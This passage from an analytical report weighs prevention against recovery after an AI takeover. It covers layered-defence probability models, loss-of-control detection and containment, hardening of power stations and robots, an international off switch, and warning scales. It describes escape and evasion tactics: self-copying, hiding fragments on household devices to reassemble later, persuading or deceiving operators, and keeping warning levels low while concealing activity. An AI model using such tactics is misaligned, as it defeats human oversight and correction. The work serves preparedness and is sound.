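| Organising face to face | Trust and places to meet | Close surveillance, or people losing the wish to resist |

Officials would probably lose their leverage first, because an AI can process tax returns and issue orders without robots. Organising online could become dangerous just as early. Soldiers would lose their leverage next if the ruler wanted only a loyal guard, because building one would take far fewer machines than replacing all the people who keep mines, power stations and factories running.

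Workers might still be able to strike after soldiers could no longer protect them by refusing to shoot. Technicians whom the AI still needed could stop its machines, but its guards could threaten them or their families without any risk of mutiny. Striking then would take more courage than striking earlier, and the strikers would have to be hard to replace.

Foreign support and moral appeal do not depend as directly on automation. Foreign support could end early if AI took over every major country at once, or last for decades if one country held out. A moral appeal could still work on a self-sufficient AI that cared about people, but people could not force it to comply.

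Meeting in person might outlast the other methods, because it needs no equipment and an AI might not try to stop it. People could use these meetings to pass down history and practical skills for generations. But meetings put no pressure on an AI that needs nothing from the people who attend, so to recover control, a resistance would have to act while its members could still stop something the AI needed.

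## What the prospects of recovery imply for prevention

The harder it would be to recover control from a dominant AI, the more effort people should put into never losing it. Vermeer studied nuclear pulses, internet shutdowns and hunter AIs, and concluded that prevention matters most. But prevention might fail, so governments also have to decide how much to spend on preparing for that. The evidence consists of simple probability models, proposals that hardly anyone has tried, and exercises with officials.

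### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence against anything that might wipe out humanity. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening. Response stops it from becoming global. Resilience lets some people survive a global catastrophe and rebuild, which is plausible because people live all over the planet and some have several years' worth of stored food. A danger causes extinction only if it gets through every layer, so the probability of extinction is

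*c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the chance of a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone.

Resilience would probably work less well against a hostile AI than against an asteroid, because an AI that wanted everyone dead could work out where people would hide. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this an agency risk.

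To apply the model to AI dominance instead of extinction, let *c* be the chance that an AI escapes human control, *g* the chance that an escaped AI becomes dominant, and *e* the chance that people never recover control from it. If these are 50%, 20% and 99%, the chance of permanent loss is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.099,

or 9.9%.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which of the three numbers would be easiest to halve, since halving any of them halves the total. Halving the 20% would mean stopping half of the escapes that would otherwise end in dominance. Halving the 99% would mean raising the chance of recovery from 1% to about 50%, which looks far harder. The same reasoning applies to a large asteroid. Once it hits, people can do little to keep the damage from becoming global, so they should spend their money on deflecting asteroids and securing food.

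With a large enough budget, it is usually best to strengthen all three layers, because the cheapest improvements to any one of them soon run out. A government with little to spend might do better to concentrate on one. The model leaves out how the layers affect each other. For example, using an AI to search a country's networks for intruders might improve the country's response to an escape, but it would also give an AI access to those networks.

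### How much a better chance of recovery is worth

The chances of escape and dominance can be combined into *p*, the chance of a takeover. If *r* is the chance that people recover control afterwards, the chance of permanent loss is

*p*(1 − *r*).

With *p* at 10% and *r* at 1%, this is again 9.9%. Cutting *p* to 9% lowers it to 8.9%. To get the same result through recovery alone, people would have to raise *r* to about 11%. Lowering *p* by one percentage point through prevention therefore has the same effect as raising *r* by about ten points.

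The comparison depends on how likely a takeover is. If *p* were 50%, lowering it by one percentage point would do only about as much good as raising the chance of recovery by two points. Somebody who thinks a takeover is likely should therefore care more about preparing for recovery than somebody who thinks it is unlikely, even if they agree about how hard recovery would be.

It also depends on cost. Suppose that lowering *p* by one point costs $10 billion, while printing repair manuals for power stations and storing them around the country costs $100 million and raises *r* from 1% to 1.5%. The manuals would reduce the chance of permanent loss by 0.05 points. The same $100 million spent on prevention would reduce it by about 0.01 points, so the manuals would be about five times better value. These prices are invented, but the example shows that some cheap preparation for recovery can be worthwhile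 even if recovery is unlikely.

The strongest case is for recovery measures that also help prevent a takeover. Suppose that hand-operated switches at power stations raise the chance of recovery, *r*, from 1% to 3%, and also lower the chance of a takeover, *p*, from 10% to 9.5% because people can cut off an escaped AI sooner. The chance of permanent loss falls from 9.9% to about 9.2%. Most of that improvement comes from preventing takeovers, even if the switches were installed to aid recovery.

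Some measures would be useful even if no AI ever tried to take over. For example, shops that can trade without electronic payments can also stay open after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) described a January 2026 meeting where members of Congress and national security experts discussed "no-regrets" preparations of this general kind. RAND adds, in a paper on international competition over AI, that a country that copes well with AI incidents may gain an advantage over its rivals as such incidents become more common.

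The formula counts only permanent loss of control. But a recovery that took fifty years would come too late for most of the people who had lost control, and many might have died in the takeover. So there would be good reasons to prevent a takeover even if recovery were guaranteed.

### Stopping an escaped AI before it is dominant

Most plans for AI emergencies belong to the response layer. Officials would carry them out after an AI had escaped, to stop it from becoming dominant, so these plans lower *p* in the formula. Someone who thinks recovery from dominance is impossible can still support all of them.

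*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), divides the work into detection, escalation and containment. Detection now relies mainly on developers, who test their own models before release and monitor them afterwards with little independent checking. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on what loss of control means and what would count as a sign of it. They also want governments to track computing power. Early detection matters most when an AI is copying itself. If the number of copies doubled every day, a week's delay would leave 128 times as many to find.

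Escalation means passing a warning to people with the authority to act on it. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that companies have procedures and rehearse them regularly, and that employees who report problems have legal protection. They also want governments to consider requiring companies to report serious risks. At OpenAI in June 2026, staff investigated an alert and let the test continue. With a fixed threshold, that decision might not have been theirs to make.

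Other work covers national plans and when to involve other countries. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria to apply in sequence and reports a trial of them on real incidents. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to generative AI emergencies in September 2025.

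Containment may fail if an AI gains control of enough resources before anyone notices, so Somani and colleagues want developers to prepare measures they can use quickly. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher argues that the right measures depend on whether the AI is resisting. Stock exchanges automatically halt trading when prices plunge, and nuclear reactors automatically shut down when readings become unsafe. Similar circuit-breakers could disconnect AI systems that were interacting too fast for people to supervise. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could introduce these now without much political difficulty. A breaker that fails should leave the systems disconnected.

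A hostile AI would adapt to automatic measures, so Gruetzemacher proposes increasingly severe steps, each of which stays in force until people have checked that the danger is over. Checking would be hard. In his example, an AI might hide pieces of itself on thousands of household devices, with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the AI when governments are reported to be reconnecting their networks. The safest remedy would be to replace the affected equipment or leave it disconnected for good, but he doubts that people would accept this after anything less than an enormous disaster.

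### Making a takeover harder to complete

Hardening means changing power stations, networks, factories and laboratories to make them difficult for an AI to seize or misuse. Gruetzemacher aims to turn situations from which people could never regain control into ones where they could, though only with extreme sacrifices. He argues that people don't need to outsmart a superintelligent AI if they rely on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around.

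He suggests, for example, that robots should stop working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from equipment that people control. The check would be built into the hardware so that new software could not remove it. Large power stations would have physical shutdown controls that nobody could override through a network, and restarting a station would require two people. Both measures would keep AI dependent on people, which could give a resistance leverage.

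The weak point is the people. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one operator to help it. Its chance of persuading both operators at one power station is only 1% if they decide independently. But if it tries the same thing at 100 power stations, its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. A convincing fake order might also deceive both operators together. One captured power station would not give an AI control of a country, though, and the failed attempts at the other stations would probably raise the alarm.

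Physical separation has failed before. The Stuxnet computer worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear plant that was not connected to the internet. Hardening would also take years, and a robot factory in one country that ignored the rules could undo much of the work. Robot authorisation is also politically dangerous, since whoever controlled the codes would control the robots. It would protect the public only if no small group could issue or withhold the codes alone.

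Developers and governments could also keep AI out of some positions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends limiting where organisations deploy AI, what tools it has and what it may do without permission. An AI that drafts maintenance schedules for a power grid can still do harm, but less than one that can operate the switches.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on AI governance goes much further and proposes an "off switch" for AI development as a whole. The switch would be a set of laws, institutions and technical controls that let countries stop dangerous AI projects and check that nobody had secretly restarted them. Inspectors would monitor the advanced chips that such projects need, and there would be limits on publishing methods that make powerful AI cheaper to build. MIRI expects countries would probably then use the switch to halt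 the most advanced development for a long time, while allowing narrower AI for purposes such as medicine.

Countries could start building the off switch without agreeing that they would ever use it. MIRI wants them to begin soon because building it could take years, and because only a few suppliers make the chips that advanced AI needs. If many more companies learned to make them, monitoring would be much harder. The main AI powers would also have to cooperate, because the off switch would lose most of its value if one of them refused.

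*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and keep as many options open as possible. It recommends this over either staking everything on winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) or slowing that race down. The strategy draws on measures that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Because it addresses conflict between countries, it would help against a rogue AI only indirectly, for example by making governments less desperate to hand their weapons over to AI.

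### Whether people would recognise the point of no return

Halting development, limiting what AI may do and hardening infrastructure are all meant to keep the point of no return distant, and they would help even if nobody knew where it was. AGI Rideout also relies mostly on keeping that point distant, since its goal is to leave leaders with choices however AI develops.

Emergency response depends much more on recognising danger in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out graded warning levels. Level 3 means a consistent pattern of incidents in deployed AI systems, and level 4 can include evidence that an AI is deliberately hiding what it does. At level 5, control has broken down and attempts to correct the AI no longer work.

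A scale like this would be useful against clumsy or impatient systems, which might climb it one level at a time. But a patient AI would try to keep the reading low, and by level 5 the point of no return may already have passed. In *AI 2027*, people lose their last chance while Agent-5 gives excellent advice and causes few visible incidents. Officials who treated a low reading as proof of safety would be worse off than if they had no scale.

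People can partly make up for poor warnings by reducing the harm of their own emergency measures. Suppose shutting down a country's power grid would cause 5% as much harm as a permanent loss of control, and would certainly stop the AI. The shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance of permanent loss is above 5%. If food reserves and backup generators halved the harm, officials could reasonably act at 2.5%, which might be weeks earlier. Gruetzemacher makes the same argument without the numbers. He thinks leaders are more likely to approve a drastic shutdown if they know people can survive it, and that an AI considering a takeover would then have more reason to take the threat seriously.

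The threat might not deter an AI that expected people to replace it soon, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges, but it might still force that AI to act before it was ready.

### Whether hope would make people careless

A company with an emergency plan might release an AI that it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory, and a minister who believed the army could always retake control might approve the release. In the earlier example, raising *r*, the chance of recovery, from 1% to 11% cuts the chance of permanent loss from 9.9% to 8.9%. But if the same confidence raised *p* by little more than one percentage point, from 10% to just over 11.1%, the benefit would disappear.

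Preparation could also have the opposite effect, because people who rehearse a disaster find out how little they can do about it. Smith and colleagues report that this happened to the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

Leaders are most likely to become complacent when they hear that a recovery plan exists but not how often it fails. A government could reduce this danger by testing its plans in public and refusing to count untested plans as a reason to approve a riskier system.

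### Whether despair would make people reckless

If losing control is permanent, almost any sacrifice might seem worthwhile to prevent it. A government that considers permanent loss a thousand times worse than a major war would accept the certainty of a major war to reduce the chance of permanent loss by slightly more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can estimate a war's effects on AI development anywhere near that precisely, so the government could use a guess to justify an attack.

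An attack might also make a takeover more likely, because total war would lower many of the barriers to military AI that Steckler describes. Rivals would probably also stop sharing information about dangerous systems.

MIRI is deeply pessimistic about what would happen after a loss of control, but it does not recommend attacks. It warns that countries could slide into war if they threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. It also rejects a national project to build superintelligence first, because this would cause a race and could let one country impose its will on everyone else. It acknowledges that any safe course would give fewer people control over AI, but it thinks an off switch that many countries build together is less likely to lead to permanent authoritarian rule than one that a single country controls after winning the race.

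In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A country that expects to withstand a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack before it happens. Restraint would still require each side to believe the other's promises, and secret AI projects would make that difficult.

If humans are unlikely to recover control from AI, that is a stronger reason to act early than to act violently. Early measures can be mild, such as inspecting data centres or keeping AI away from weapons, because nothing has gone wrong yet. The measures still available later are the most likely to kill people or put a few officials in charge of everyone. Gruetzemacher warns that a recovery that concentrated power or closed off future choices would also be a kind of failure.

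### Whether takeover stories distract from nearer dangers

Steckler doubts that a rogue AI could overthrow governments by force. He thinks that talking about it could make misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) harder to deal with, because policymakers and national security professionals may dismiss dramatic takeover stories and then the people who tell them. He would prefer campaigners to focus on existing dangers, especially poorly controlled military AI, and argues that many of the remedies would also reduce the risk of a takeover.

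The armed forces illustrate this overlap. Steckler, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, quotes a strategy from the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that calls for an "AI-first" military. Rules that kept trained crews in charge of weapons would reduce the risk of an AI firing on the wrong target next year, and would also preserve forces that a rogue AI could not easily command. An officer could support these rules for the first reason without believing in a takeover.

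But the overlap is incomplete. A government that worried only about weapon accidents might never ask whether an AI was secretly shaping its successor, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. It would also have little reason to build an off switch for all advanced AI development, or to check whether its ministries could still work without AI. Some of these measures take years, so waiting until everyone believed the danger was real could mean starting too late.

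Steckler may also underestimate how willing officials are to listen. In November 2026, a month after he published his essay, Britain's AI Security Institute warned the prime minister that AI might outpace people's ability to control it. The warning was not about robot armies, which fits his advice on presentation. Campaigners can present current dangers first to a defence committee and still ask for measures that only a takeover would make necessary.

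### Finding missing plans in unlikely stories

Backcasting lets planners use takeover stories without treating them as forecasts. They work back from a bad ending to the last point when someone could have changed it, list what that person would have needed, and check whether it exists today. This can be useful even if the story never comes true, because it may reveal that a shutdown procedure or telephone number is missing now.

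In *Horizon Zero Dawn*, nobody can switch off Faro's robots. Armies own nothing like them today, but officials could still ask who can disable each military robot in service, and whether those people could do it if the maker refused to help. *The Fall of Hyperion* raises the question of how long a city could feed itself without its networks. A reader of *Player Piano* might ask who would run the water supply the morning after people switched off the AI.

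Exercises do something similar with people who would have to act. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each of RAND's Day After exercises presents an urgent crisis that is also a step towards a possible future. Players respond as the crisis unfolds, and the organisers can then see what the players lacked. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France that used the same method. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers facing a simulated crisis involving AI.

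Backcasting can also suggest the wrong preparations. Someone who has watched many films about robot wars might spend money looking for the AI's central computer, though a competent AI would not have one. Organisers can write a scenario around a gap they already want the government to fill. Planners can guard against both problems by changing the plot and seeing which needs remain. A weapon against a central computer is useless if the AI has copies everywhere, but a water company that can work by hand is useful in either version. Planners would still have to compare the cost of preparing the water company with the cost of preventing an escape.
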